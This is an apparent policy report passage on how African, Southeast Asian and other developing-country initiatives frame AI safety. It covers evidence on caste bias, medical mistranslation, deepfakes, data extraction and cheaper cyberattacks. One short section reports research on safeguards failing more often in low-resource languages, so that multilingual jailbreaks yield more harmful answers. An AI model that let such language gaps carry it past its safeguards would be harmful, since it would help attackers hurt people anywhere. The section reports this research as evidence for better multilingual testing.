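- **Digital:** cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation, child sexual abuse images, online violence against women and illegal surveillance.
- **Political and social:** fake media that weaken trust in government and discourage people from taking part in democracy.
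- **Physical:** failures or attacks once generative AI is part of critical infrastructure and military systems.

According to a footnote, this list comes from an annex to the British government's discussion paper on frontier AI. Africa's main joint statement on AI safety therefore uses material from a government whose agenda developing countries supposedly reject.

The same section warns that AI could escalate a conflict. If a system wrongly predicted an attack, one state might put its forces on alert, and its rivals would do the same. This risk has little to do with bias or misinformation, but the section does not mention biological weapons or models that escape human control. Elsewhere, however, the strategy asks governments for rules on "advanced and complex AI Systems".

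The strategy calls for the African Union to designate a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, hold a yearly conference on the subject and set up an expert group on AI, peace and security. Segun and colleagues report that the union has since appointed the experts. In August 2025 the researchers were still proposing a yearly forum, and no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. They also found that the strategy put little emphasis on technical measures, such as tools to detect the disinformation it warns about.

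The African Union's 2025 conference on AI was mainly about prosperity. People from more than 40 African countries took part, according to a press release from the union. The union's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration* summarises the conference's communiqué, which declared AI a strategic priority and promised work on infrastructure, data, computing power, skills and research, and lastly on reducing the risks to society.

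Around 50 African governments endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025. It proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa and the African AI Council. Wiaterek and colleagues call the declaration's vision "techno-optimist" and say it paid less attention to systemic risk, and Segun and colleagues found little in it about safety. The $60 billion is a target rather than a budget, but the strategy's safety proposals have no comparable figure. This fits the emphasis on development that Iluobe and Selvan found in national strategies.

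### Southeast Asia

Unlike the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has agreed to create a body devoted to AI safety. Its leaders adopted a declaration on the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE, in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists ten participating states. Timor-Leste joined ASEAN the same day, and all 11 countries belong to the Group of 77.

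ASEAN (2025) opens its declaration by expressing an interest in realizing AI's potential while reducing its risks. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists the risks as misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical capacity among members. The network is to share knowledge, coordinate research and support national and regional safeguards. It is voluntary and non-binding, and the leaders left ministers to decide how to run and fund it.

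Nine months after the declaration, the network still did not formally exist. In January 2026 Malaysia's digital minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). In July ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), said in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* that the network "will be formally established within this year".

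Over the same period, ASEAN finished negotiating a legally binding agreement on the digital economy, due for signing in November 2026. The contrast suggests that members take digital trade more seriously than AI safety, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the trade talks began two years before the safety declaration.

Kao's list of dangers is longer than the one in CADE's summary. Bernama's *ASEAN To Establish AI Safety Initiative* reports that Kao, in a July 2025 speech, warned of bias, manipulation, misinformation, deepfakes, cybersecurity breaches, lost privacy and deeper inequality. Kao also said that autonomous AI agents lack ethical reasoning. A year later, Kao described a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". This was a single remark with no policy attached, but it is closer to a concern about loss of control than to one about bias. Kao gave both speeches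 in Shanghai, at conferences China hosted.

The network gets outside help with training rather than testing. In a text from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Japan and ASEAN commit to cooperate on a partnership programme for the network "which focuses on capacity building".

ASEAN leaders discussed a wide range of AI issues when they met in Manila in November 2026. Malaysia wanted ASEAN and China to cooperate on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops or who governs it, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026) reports that India and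 ASEAN promised to use AI responsibly in assessing disaster risks, issuing early warnings and coordinating responses.

AI adoption is likely to stay near the top of ASEAN's agenda. The Philippines, which chaired ASEAN in 2026, drafted a leaders' declaration on helping small businesses grow with AI. Singapore chairs next and plans to build on that work with shared AI tools and easier cross-border data flows, according to Baharudin (2026) in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*. Singapore also has more experience testing models than any other member, so its year as chair should indicate how much the safety network matters to it.

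### A network of researchers

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI has the plans that come closest to testing. Researchers launched it on 20 February 2026 at the New Delhi summit, in a session that advertised it as the "Global South AI Safety Research Network". Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) names the founders as Digital Futures Lab in India, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps.

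None of the founders is a government, so the network reflects what researchers in developing countries want more than what ministers do. It does have official support. Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission said officials had discussed the idea with the founders for months. Singh accepted that frontier models pose risks but said that identifying those risks was not enough, because countries also need tools and benchmarks to deal with them, and most benchmarks are in English.

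Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, argued that many developing countries are unlikely to have a safety institute of their own soon. Civil society groups could fill part of the gap because they work close to the people who use AI, and so notice problems that laboratory tests miss. Aneja announced five projects for the first year:

- benchmarks for how well models work in several languages
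- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in a database of incidents
- guidance on what governments should check before they buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, starting with AI's effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI health tools meet the needs of doctors and other staff

All five are about deployment risk or methods for studying it, and none is specifically about misinformation. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, wanted a broader definition of safety that included misinformation and environmental damage as well as bias.

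The speakers described dangers that a tester in California, without local knowledge, would be unlikely to think of. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that a phrase meaning a pregnant woman's waters have broken can be translated into English as "thrown away water", so a chatbot might miss an emergency. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub raised a more speculative fear, that a farming assistant with a male voice could provoke violence in some homes.

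The network may struggle to cover many languages. Africa alone has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Masakhane works on about 50. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could extend careful, community-led evaluation to thousands of languages and keep paying for it. Microsoft offered to invest in infrastructure and share data. This would help, but the network would then depend partly on a company whose products it might need to criticise.

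Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant, an IT company, raised a different problem, which is that "there is no penalty of not being safe." The work on government purchasing is a partial answer, since a seller loses a sale when a ministry refuses to buy a badly tested system.

Some of these African and international initiatives involve the same people. The Global Center on AI Governance helped found the network, and Samuel Segun and Rachel Adams, the African agenda's first two authors, work there. Adams also contributed to the African Union's strategy. The similar priorities of the network, the agenda and the strategy are therefore weaker evidence of wide agreement than they seem.

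### BRICS and Latin America

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. It has since admitted others, such as Egypt, Ethiopia and Indonesia. It is a poor guide to what developing countries want, because Russia is outside the Group of 77 and China builds frontier models. In July 2025, its leaders issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro on the global governance of AI. They wanted the UN at the centre of governance, respect for national sovereignty and fair access to the technology for developing countries. They also raised data protection and fair payment for the owners of material that companies use to train models, so data extraction is more prominent in this statement than in most of the other texts. BRICS has no permanent secretariat and no laboratory for testing AI.

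Latin American governments have concentrated on ethics. In October 2023, ministers and senior officials from 20 Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Santiago Declaration at a meeting that Chile organised with UNESCO and CAF, a regional development bank. They wanted the region to have a common voice on AI and to apply UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which covers matters such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. A second meeting, in Montevideo a year later, produced a roadmap whose topics included regulation, jobs and the protection of vulnerable groups.

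These texts fit the popular claim better than ASEAN's or the African Union's, at least on bias. But Chile signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm, about a week after hosting the Santiago meeting, so its government evidently saw no conflict in supporting both.

### What China offers

China's main proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in July 2025. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at a conference a year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a partnership to help countries build their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap". At the same conference, China's planning agency issued an action plan with eight areas of cooperation, including computing power, open ecosystems and "security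 governance".

Experts at a Brookings dialogue that July noted that few African countries and no Western ones had signed, and described the organisation as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing models openly than through diplomacy.

Chinese state media coverage has the same emphasis. Xinhua's *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026) covers a forum in Cairo where speakers praised open models, applications in local languages, and uses in farming and health care. Security appears once, in a list with ethics, data governance and standards. Essam Sharaf, a former Egyptian prime minister, warned at the forum that AI could make developing countries more dependent on foreign software, data and computing power. He did not single out China, but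 Chinese systems could create that dependence as easily as American ones.

China's formal position on safety is broader. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposes discrimination, disinformation and the misuse of personal data, and calls on countries to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI. It also asks developers to always keep AI under human control, and proposes testing systems according to their level of risk. These principles do not commit China to test anything for another country.

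One Chinese offer does deal with testing. In Geneva in July 2026, a research academy under the Chinese government invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate models. This could help a country with few testers of its own, although it might hesitate to rely on Chinese benchmarks to judge Chinese products.

Open models have mixed effects on safety. A university in Nairobi can download one and test it in Kiswahili without asking the developer's permission, which it cannot do with an unreleased American model. But once an open model has been released, nobody can recall it if the tests find problems.

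The United States has competing offers, which also contain little about safety. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 other countries joined it in a June 2026 statement on AI that favoured growth. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined its alliance on chips and minerals around the same time.

### Proposals for an African institute

Several people have proposed a joint African body for AI safety. Segun and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Rumman Chowdhury that called for an institute, and a 2025 proposal by Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo for a safety taskforce under the African AI Council. Their own plan is more detailed and has five points:

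1. **Human rights.** Governments would base their policies on the rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms.
2. **An African AI Safety Institute.** It would test models developed in Africa, study risks across the region and advise governments. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. **Public education.** Schools, online courses and media campaigns would teach people how AI works and how to recognise false content.
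4. **Early warning.** A monitoring system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio. Benchmarks in at least 25 African languages would measure how well it worked.
5. **A yearly forum.** All 55 members of the African Union would take part, with a mandate of at least ten years. The forum would publish an annual report, draft model laws and negotiate jointly with technology companies.

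The first point covers bias and discrimination, and the second, third and fourth cover misinformation. Frontier models appear only in the second, as something to test once the institute has the computers. On this evidence, the popular claim that cooperation focuses on bias and misinformation rather than frontier risk describes African researchers better than African governments.

The early-warning system is the riskiest part of the plan. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police have used facial recognition to track down suspects, which alarmed activists, and that Nigeria's government asked Twitter for access that would let it delete posts it disliked. Governments like these could turn a tool that detects "incendiary narratives" in Oromo or Kiswahili against their critics. The plan would give journalists and peace campaigners access to the warnings as well as officials, which helps,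 but it does not specify who would decide what counts as disinformation. It would be safer for an independent institute to run the system than a ministry.

### Why share one?

Limited capacity is the best argument for a shared institute. Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres, according to Segun and colleagues. Of the African countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI, only Kenya had evidence of work on safety, accuracy or reliability in all three of the index's categories: government frameworks, government action and work by other organisations. Most countries could not staff an institute alone, and those that could would probably compete for the same few specialists.

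Sharing test results also avoids duplicate work. Kiswahili is spoken in several countries, so a test done in Nairobi is useful in Dar es Salaam. The same is true of tests in Hausa, French and Arabic. A company that ignored a request for information from Malawi might answer one from 54 states, particularly if they also agreed not to buy systems that failed the tests.

The difficulties are mostly political. African states differ in their laws, in how they treat their critics and in how much AI they use. South Africa or Egypt might pay for most of the work and expect to choose the subjects, while a small country might get reports about systems its clinics do not have. National regulators would also have to act on the findings, and in many countries they are weak. Segun and colleagues suggest funding from companies and non-profits but give no figure, and an institute that depended on grants from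 AI companies would have trouble appearing independent.

An institute that wanted to test unreleased models would also have to keep them secret. Segun and colleagues recall 2020 allegations that China had spied on the African Union's headquarters through the building's security cameras, which China denied. A frontier developer would probably ask about the allegations, whether or not they were true.

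ASEAN's experience suggests a new regional secretariat takes a long time to set up. Starting with a small group of countries that already have some capacity might be quicker. Segun and colleagues suggest building on Kenya's place in the international network of institutes. The African Union's strategy already provides for a centre of excellence, so governments would not need to agree on the principle again.

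### Which risks they name, and who tests for them

The table compares the initiatives that list risks or set out a programme of work on safety. It leaves out the Kigali, BRICS and Latin American declarations, which created no such programme. "Access" includes gaps in skills and technology, and a dash means the text or plan does not name the risk.

| | Bias | Misinformation | Data | Cyber | Frontier | Access |
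|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union strategy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| ASEAN network's declaration, as CADE summarises it | – | Yes | – | Partly | – | Yes |
| ASEAN secretary-general's speeches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Global South Network's five projects | Partly | – | – | – | – | Partly |
| Segun and colleagues' plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
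| China's 2023 initiative | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Access is the only topic with an entry in all six rows of the table. Misinformation and cybersecurity each appear in five, as does bias if a partial mention counts. The popular claim leaves out cybersecurity. Frontier risk is the only topic without a "yes". Its partial entries refer to military escalation for the African Union, a remark about machines surpassing humans for ASEAN, hopes of testing frontier models for the African institute, and human control for China. None of the six names biological weapons.

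The table doesn't show how much work lies behind each entry. The Global South Network has the emptiest row but the most specific plans, because it lists projects rather than concerns. The African Union and ASEAN have so far produced mainly strategies, guides, expert groups and meetings. Their member states do most of the testing that exists. Singapore has its own safety institute, and Kenya takes part in the international network, which runs joint tests. A health ministry in Laos or Malawi that wants a chatbot checked must still ask a foreign institute, a university or the company selling it.

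## How bias, misinformation and data extraction do harm, and how much

Few developing countries test AI systems themselves, so most evidence on present harms comes from university researchers, journalists and the occasional court case. Much of it consists of error rates. Researchers can show that a model gives one group worse answers than another, but they rarely check whether the people who got those answers lost money, fell ill or changed their vote.

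### How a model comes to treat groups differently

A model can become biased if its training data contains too few examples from a group, or if the examples reflect prejudice. If only one document in a thousand comes from a small community, a model can do well in training while doing badly on that community, because its mistakes there barely affect its overall score. Text about women and low-caste Indians is plentiful, but much of it repeats old prejudices, and a language model that learns to predict the next word learns to repeat them too.

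Deleting caste or religion from the data may not prevent bias, because a surname, district or school can reveal either. *ASTRA*, a catalogue of AI safety risks for India, points out that many Indians use initials to hide their caste (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026). This may protect them from prejudice, but it also makes it harder for an auditor to check whether a lender's software rejects one caste more often than another.

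Caste is a hereditary ranking with Brahmins near the top and Dalits at the bottom, and it still affects whom many Indians marry and what they earn. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) describes a test in which models filled in a missing word. GPT-4o favoured higher castes such as Brahmins and Kayasthas, while DeepSeek V3 favoured Brahmins and Banias and chose Valmikis and Chamars too rarely. Both models are now old. The researchers reduced the skew in several smaller models by changing how they choose words as they write, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

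*Sima AIunty* (2026) took real matrimonial profiles, varied caste and income, and asked five families of models how acceptable, stable and compatible each match would be. The models rated matches within a caste up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. Ratings fell as the distance between the two castes grew, with an additional penalty for Dalits. The prompts asked for the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a particular caste, and one question was about social acceptance, so some of the gap may be an accurate prediction of other people's prejudice. Even so, a matchmaking website that ranked candidates by these scores would help keep castes apart.

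The largest of these tests, *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), uses 39,150 prompts in which an Indian technology worker or graduate asks what salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what to charge a client. It compares the answers to prompts that are identical except for one detail, which could be the person's caste, religion, region, gender, disability, or whether they come from a city or a village. The gap between two answers is their difference divided by their average, so if a model suggests 900,000 rupees to one person and 1.1 million to another, the gap is 20%.

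The average gap across nine models in use in spring 2026 was 20.2%. This figure covers all six kinds of detail, not just caste. For most models, the widest gaps were between urban and rural users. The models' averages ranged from 8.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, which an Indian company developed. So a country's own model is not always fairer to its people than a foreign one, which weakens the case for national models as the remedy.

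A gap does not necessarily show discrimination, because the measure counts differences in both directions. A model whose answers change erratically whenever a word changes will score badly even if it favours nobody. Nair and colleagues also checked whether the same groups kept coming out ahead, using a statistic that is 1 when the order of the groups never changes and close to 0 when it changes at random. The highest average was only 0.344, for Claude Opus 4.7 when the prompts mixed Hindi and English. The two models with the largest gaps scored lowest on this statistic. The results were statistically significant, so some groups do tend to get lower figures, but much of the 20.2% looks like instability.

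Which groups were disadvantaged also depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave lower figures to Muslims, Christians and Sikhs than to Jains, while Claude Opus 4.7's figures hardly differed by religion. An employer or agency that checked one model for bias would therefore learn little about bias in another.

Erratic advice can still cost people money, since someone given a low number may ask for less. India had 73 million daily ChatGPT users by December 2025, so even small effects could add up. But the prompts stated each person's identity outright, which real users seldom do, and nobody has checked what people asked for after getting the advice.

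### From an error rate to a lost benefit

Aggarwal and colleagues think India should worry more about welfare systems that miss the people who need them than about self-driving cars. They also say India has too few documented cases of AI harm to base a risk classification on. A hypothetical example can still show how a modest difference in error rates affects who loses a benefit.

Suppose a welfare office uses software to look for fraud and stops a person's payments whenever the software flags a claim. Of the office's 100,000 claimants, 80,000 speak the national language and 20,000 speak a minority language. In both groups 2% of claims are fraudulent, and the software catches 80% of those. But its developers trained it mostly on documents in the national language, and clerks spell minority names in several ways, so it sometimes mistakes one honest person for two people claiming under similar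 names. Its false-positive rate, the share of honest people it flags, is 1% for speakers of the national language and 6% for speakers of the minority language.

| | National language | Minority language |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest claimants | 78,400 | 19,600 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 6% |
| Honest people who lose their benefit | 784 | 1,176 |
| Fraudulent claims caught | 1,280 | 320 |
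| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 62% | 21% |

Minority speakers are a fifth of the claimants but 60% of the honest people who lose their benefit. The minister might never notice, because the software judges 97.6% of all claims correctly. If the developers had tested it only on speakers of the national language, they would have reported an accuracy of 98.6%.

Appeals can make the imbalance worse. Suppose half of the wrongly flagged national-language speakers get their money back, but only a quarter of the minority-language speakers do because the forms are not in their language. Then 392 national-language speakers and 882 minority-language speakers still lose out, and the minority's share of those losing out rises to 69%.

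The office could require stronger evidence before it stopped a minority speaker's payments. Suppose this cut the false-positive rate to 1% but the software then caught only half of the fraud in that group. Then 980 more honest people would keep their benefit, and the office would pay 120 more fraudulent claims. Most people would probably accept that trade-off. Better training data could avoid the trade-off, but it takes time and money to collect.

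The example is simple partly because both groups cheat equally often. If one group cheated more often, and the software still flagged some honest people, the office generally could not make three rates equal for both groups at once: the share of honest people flagged, the share of fraud caught, and the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent. Somebody would have to make a political decision about which kind of fairness mattered more, and testing the software could inform that decision but not settle it.

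### When a translation endangers a patient

Language failures are the best-documented of the present harms. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives an example from Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In a sentence telling patients that they had received intravenous antibiotics, machine translation changed "antibiotics" to "insecticides". It also changed smallpox to syphilis and gonorrhoea to diabetes.

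The example comes from Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*. They used Google Translate to translate sentences from the World Health Organization's online health information and a Boston hospital's discharge notes into Tigrinya and Amharic. Native speakers judged 1,000 translations for accuracy and danger, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked their judgments.

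The translations failed to preserve the meaning of 46.6% of the sentences from discharge notes and 38.5% of those from the health information. In the discharge notes, more than 17% of the mistranslations posed a high clinical risk. One dropped the "non" from "strict non-weight bearing", which turned it into an instruction to put weight on an injured limb. Another gave a dose but left out the name of the drug, amoxicillin. Google Translate made the antibiotics error consistently in Tigrinya.

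These percentages overstate how often ordinary sentences go wrong. Nigatu and colleagues wanted a wide range of errors, so they chose sentences with many medical terms and deliberately included some that came out badly when translated into the other language and back into English. They also measured possible harm rather than injuries to patients. A nurse who read out "insecticide" would probably check it, but a patient alone at home with a discharge sheet might not.

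To get better translations from the same software, Nigatu and colleagues tried having a language model simplify the English first, and separately tried translating through Arabic, a related language for which Google Translate works much better. Both methods removed some errors and introduced others. When the model simplified a sentence about a "stump", for instance, it added that the missing limb was a hand. Neither method stopped "antibiotics" from becoming "insecticide" in Tigrinya, and a clearer sentence could make that mistake more convincing.

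Newer language models do not necessarily do better. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) includes a test of Google's Gemini on Dinka, a language of South Sudan. The phrase "and with your history of diabetes" came out as "What is the name you have been given in the sugar?" A reader can at least tell that this is wrong. In Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, Gemini sometimes gave the opposite of the intended meaning, which is harder to spot. Its errors in Nigerian Fulfulde were fewer and milder. For example, a doctor could work out that "breath runs out" meant shortness of breath.

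The panel also reports some successes with medical AI in developing countries. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to a tool that translates to and from Kinyarwanda, and clinical support in English improved outcomes in Kenya. One health assistant in a national app assessed patients with 93% accuracy, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. The panel advises keeping AI out of high-stakes settings until someone has adapted it, limited what it does and tested it in the local language. It found that the gap between widely used languages and the rest is not narrowing, although more than 1,000 neglected languages already have enough data and digital infrastructure for developers to include them.

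### Weaker safeguards, and why both agendas need them fixed

The United Nations panel says that models produce unsafe answers more readily in low-resource languages than in English. This is probably true, but the panel cites less evidence for it than for the translation failures. One of its two references, Nigatu and colleagues, did not test safeguards. The other, *All Languages Matter* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), found that four models gave more unsafe answers to questions in other languages than in English. Those languages included Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, which have far more digital text than Tigrinya.

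*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. But it tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are long out of date, so the ratio may no longer hold.

Safeguards can also fail because their designers had a different country in mind. The panel's example is an AI-assisted scam in East Africa, which might use a local language and a mobile money service. A filter designed to detect fake American bank messages could easily miss it.

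This finding belongs to both agendas because the same gap can hurt both chatbot users and other people. It could lead a chatbot to give a Tigrinya speaker dangerous medical advice, or let someone get help with a cyberattack that harms people anywhere in the world.

Bad translation and weak safeguards may not improve together. A model that barely understands a language translates it badly, but is also of little use to criminals in that language. As developers improve the model's grasp of the language, its translations become safer, but its safeguards in that language matter more because criminals can do more with it.

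The overlap also makes testing cheaper, because the same Hausa speakers could check whether a model gives sound advice about malaria and whether it refuses to help with a weapon. South Korea's AI safety institute already treats language as part of its job. Two of its researchers wrote *Building Safer AI for All Languages* with staff of the UN Development Programme (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026).

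The UN panel returned to the subject in a brief on capacity-building, published on 22 November, the day before the Bridgetown summit. According to allAfrica, the brief endorses local-language tests as a way to show where systems fall short or are unsafe. The problem affects Caribbean creoles as well as African languages, so it directly concerned the summit's hosts. Orembo wants similar tests, but would examine how institutions use a system as well as its output.

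### Deepfakes and elections

For a false story to change an election, somebody has to make it, enough voters have to see it, and some of them have to vote differently or stay at home as a result. AI has made the first step much cheaper, but there is less evidence about the other two.

The panel cites a count of 82 deepfakes that impersonated public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Thirty of those countries held elections in that period or planned to hold them in 2024. That is only about two per country, but the count leaves out any deepfakes researchers didn't find and doesn't measure how many people believed them.

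None of the panel's main election cases comes from a developing country. In the United States, automated calls used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in a primary. A fake recording of an opposition politician circulated shortly before a parliamentary election, apparently Slovakia's in 2023. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in 2024 because of online interference, but that dispute was partly about whether a social media platform's algorithm had favoured one candidate, which is a different problem from fake videos. The platform denied favouring the candidate.

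The African cases are weaker than they first appear. Segun and colleagues report three:

- **Ghana.** OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about the presidential election. This shows that people tried to influence the vote with AI, but not that they succeeded.
- **Kenya.** Segun and colleagues say that altered audio and automated accounts worsened ethnic tensions during the 2022 election. The BBC article they cite is about false claims over academic qualifications, which people can invent without AI.
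- **Ethiopia.** They say that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech inflamed the Tigray war. The war ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their source is about hate speech on Facebook and Telegram. Human authors probably wrote most of it.

Misinformation can kill. Segun and colleagues describe attacks on health workers during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2020. But those attacks happened before cheap generative AI, so they show how dangerous rumours can be, not how much AI has added to the danger.

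A count of fakes would miss some of the damage. The panel describes a "liar's dividend", meaning that once people know about deepfakes, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as one without using any AI.

Deepfakes have done more measurable harm to people outside politics than to politicians. The panel reports an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. It also says that nearly all deepfake pornography targets women and girls, including journalists, and that this can drive women out of public life. These images do harm even if nobody believes they are real, so someone who thinks of the problem as "misinformation" could easily overlook the victims.

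### Can a chatbot change people's votes?

Experiments give a better idea of the last step, whether people change their minds. The panel reports that, in experiments with British adults, extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. In laboratory tests, one model tuned for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. Between 15% and 40% of the claims such models made were probably misinformation, and the false claims were as persuasive as the true ones. With suitable training, small open models can be as persuasive as the best ones, so a campaign would not need much money.

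These results may overstate what a chatbot could do in a real election, because people in an experiment have agreed to listen to it. People who sit down to discuss a policy with a good debater may change their minds, but those who want a recipe or help with a letter may ignore the politics. A party might gain a lot if it could get voters to talk openly with its chatbot, but most voters have other things to do, and the party's opponents could build a chatbot too.

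It is unclear how far this applies to voters in Ghana or Bangladesh. The panel warns that evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. A model may produce weaker arguments in Twi than in English, which would make it less persuasive. But people with few independent newspapers may have less chance to check its claims. Persuasion can also do good. Two papers the panel cites report that conversations with AI made people less likely to believe conspiracy theories.

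Governments have mostly focused on false content rather than persuasion. India's rules on synthetic media, which took effect in February 2026, require platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video prominently. They also cut the time platforms have to obey many official takedown orders from 36 hours to three. Labels should help people who see an unfamiliar video on a large platform. They will do less about recordings shared in private chats, and people who want to deceive voters will try to avoid the labels. The three-hour deadline gives platforms little time to question an order, which could help a government remove criticism as well as fakes.

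### Data work and biometric collection

Data extraction is harder to measure than bias because people use the term for several things. Segun and colleagues describe American and Chinese strategies in Africa as "something of a digital land grab", and cite Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in data centres there. The investment could make African governments dependent on a foreign supplier, but building data centres does not by itself mean taking anyone's data. The charge of extraction is stronger when applied to low-paid data work and the collection of personal information.

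The best-known case of data work is from Kenya. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, had paid workers there about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The workers read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. Workers told the magazine that the material had scarred them psychologically.

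Whether the pay was exploitative depends partly on what it is compared with. The workers received a small share of what OpenAI paid for the work, but their pay may have been ordinary compared with other jobs in Nairobi. The psychological harm is easier to condemn, because counselling and limits on daily exposure would have cost OpenAI little. Some safety features also depend on this labour, and people in rich countries got a less offensive chatbot partly because Kenyans had read the worst material.

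Nobody knows how typical this was. The UN panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the AI supply chain, including how data is collected and labelled. The *Time* report is also nearly four years old, and developers now use more synthetic data and automated feedback. This shift may spare some people traumatic work, but it may also take away jobs they wanted.

Worldcoin is a clearer case of data extraction because a court ruled on it. The project, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises to create a digital identity that proves they are human. In Kenya it offered people cryptocurrency worth roughly $50 for signing up, and long queues formed in Nairobi. The government suspended its operations in August 2023. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, took the case to the High Court.

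In May 2025 the court ruled that Worldcoin had broken Kenya's data protection law by collecting people's biometric data without first adequately assessing the risks to their privacy, and by using cryptocurrency to induce them to consent. The judge ordered Worldcoin to delete the data within seven days, under the supervision of the data protection commissioner.

The point about consent matters most for poor countries. An offer of fifty dollars puts far more pressure on a Kenyan labourer, for whom it is several days' wages, than on a software engineer in California. An iris scan is also unusually sensitive, because someone whose scan is stolen can't change their eyes the way they could change a password.

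The ruling shows that ordinary law can deal with some data extraction without an AI safety institute. Kenya had a data protection act, a regulator, a group willing to sue and a court that would rule against a well-funded foreign company. Many developing countries lack these, and even in Kenya the ruling came 21 months after the suspension. Deleting the scans would protect people from future leaks, but if a company had already trained its software on such images, deleting them would not change the software.

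## Whether frontier hazards reach countries that build no frontier models

Abungu and colleagues argued that no government can keep a dangerous model out of its country, but their argument does not show how much damage such models have done. Cyberattacks are the best case to check because they leave records that investigators can examine. A criminal can use a model built in another country to break into a hospital in a third.

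### How cheaper attacks reach poorer targets

Computers in most countries run much the same software. SQLite, a small database program, is part of nearly every major operating system and web browser, and much of modern computing depends on Linux. A flaw in either exposes computers in Lusaka as well as in London.

To attack through a software flaw, hackers have to find it and write code that exploits it. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), this used to take days for previously unreported flaws, but AI can cut the time to a few minutes. Google's Big Sleep system found flaws in SQLite. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found and exploited unknown flaws in Linux and in every major browser the company tested it on.

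Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. The software's maker then publishes a patch, which protects everyone who installs it. But attackers can compare the old version of the program with the new one to work out where the flaw is. Suppose AI cuts the time they need to turn a patch into a working attack from ten days to one.

| Days an organisation takes to install the patch | Days exposed when an attack takes ten days to write | Days exposed when it takes one day |
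|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 30 | 20 | 29 |
| 90 | 80 | 89 |

Faster attacks matter most to organisations that patch within a week, which used to be safe. A ministry that takes three months to patch was already exposed for most of that time, so faster attacks are not the main reason to expect AI to make things worse for organisations that patch slowly.

Cost is probably a better reason. A gang that expects to get $5,000 out of a district hospital won't pay an expert $20,000 to break in, but it might try if a model brought the cost down to $500. Organisations that were once too poor to be worth attacking then become targets. Speaking a small language used to offer some protection too, but the World Bank warns that criminals can now write convincing phishing messages in local languages to trick people into giving away passwords.

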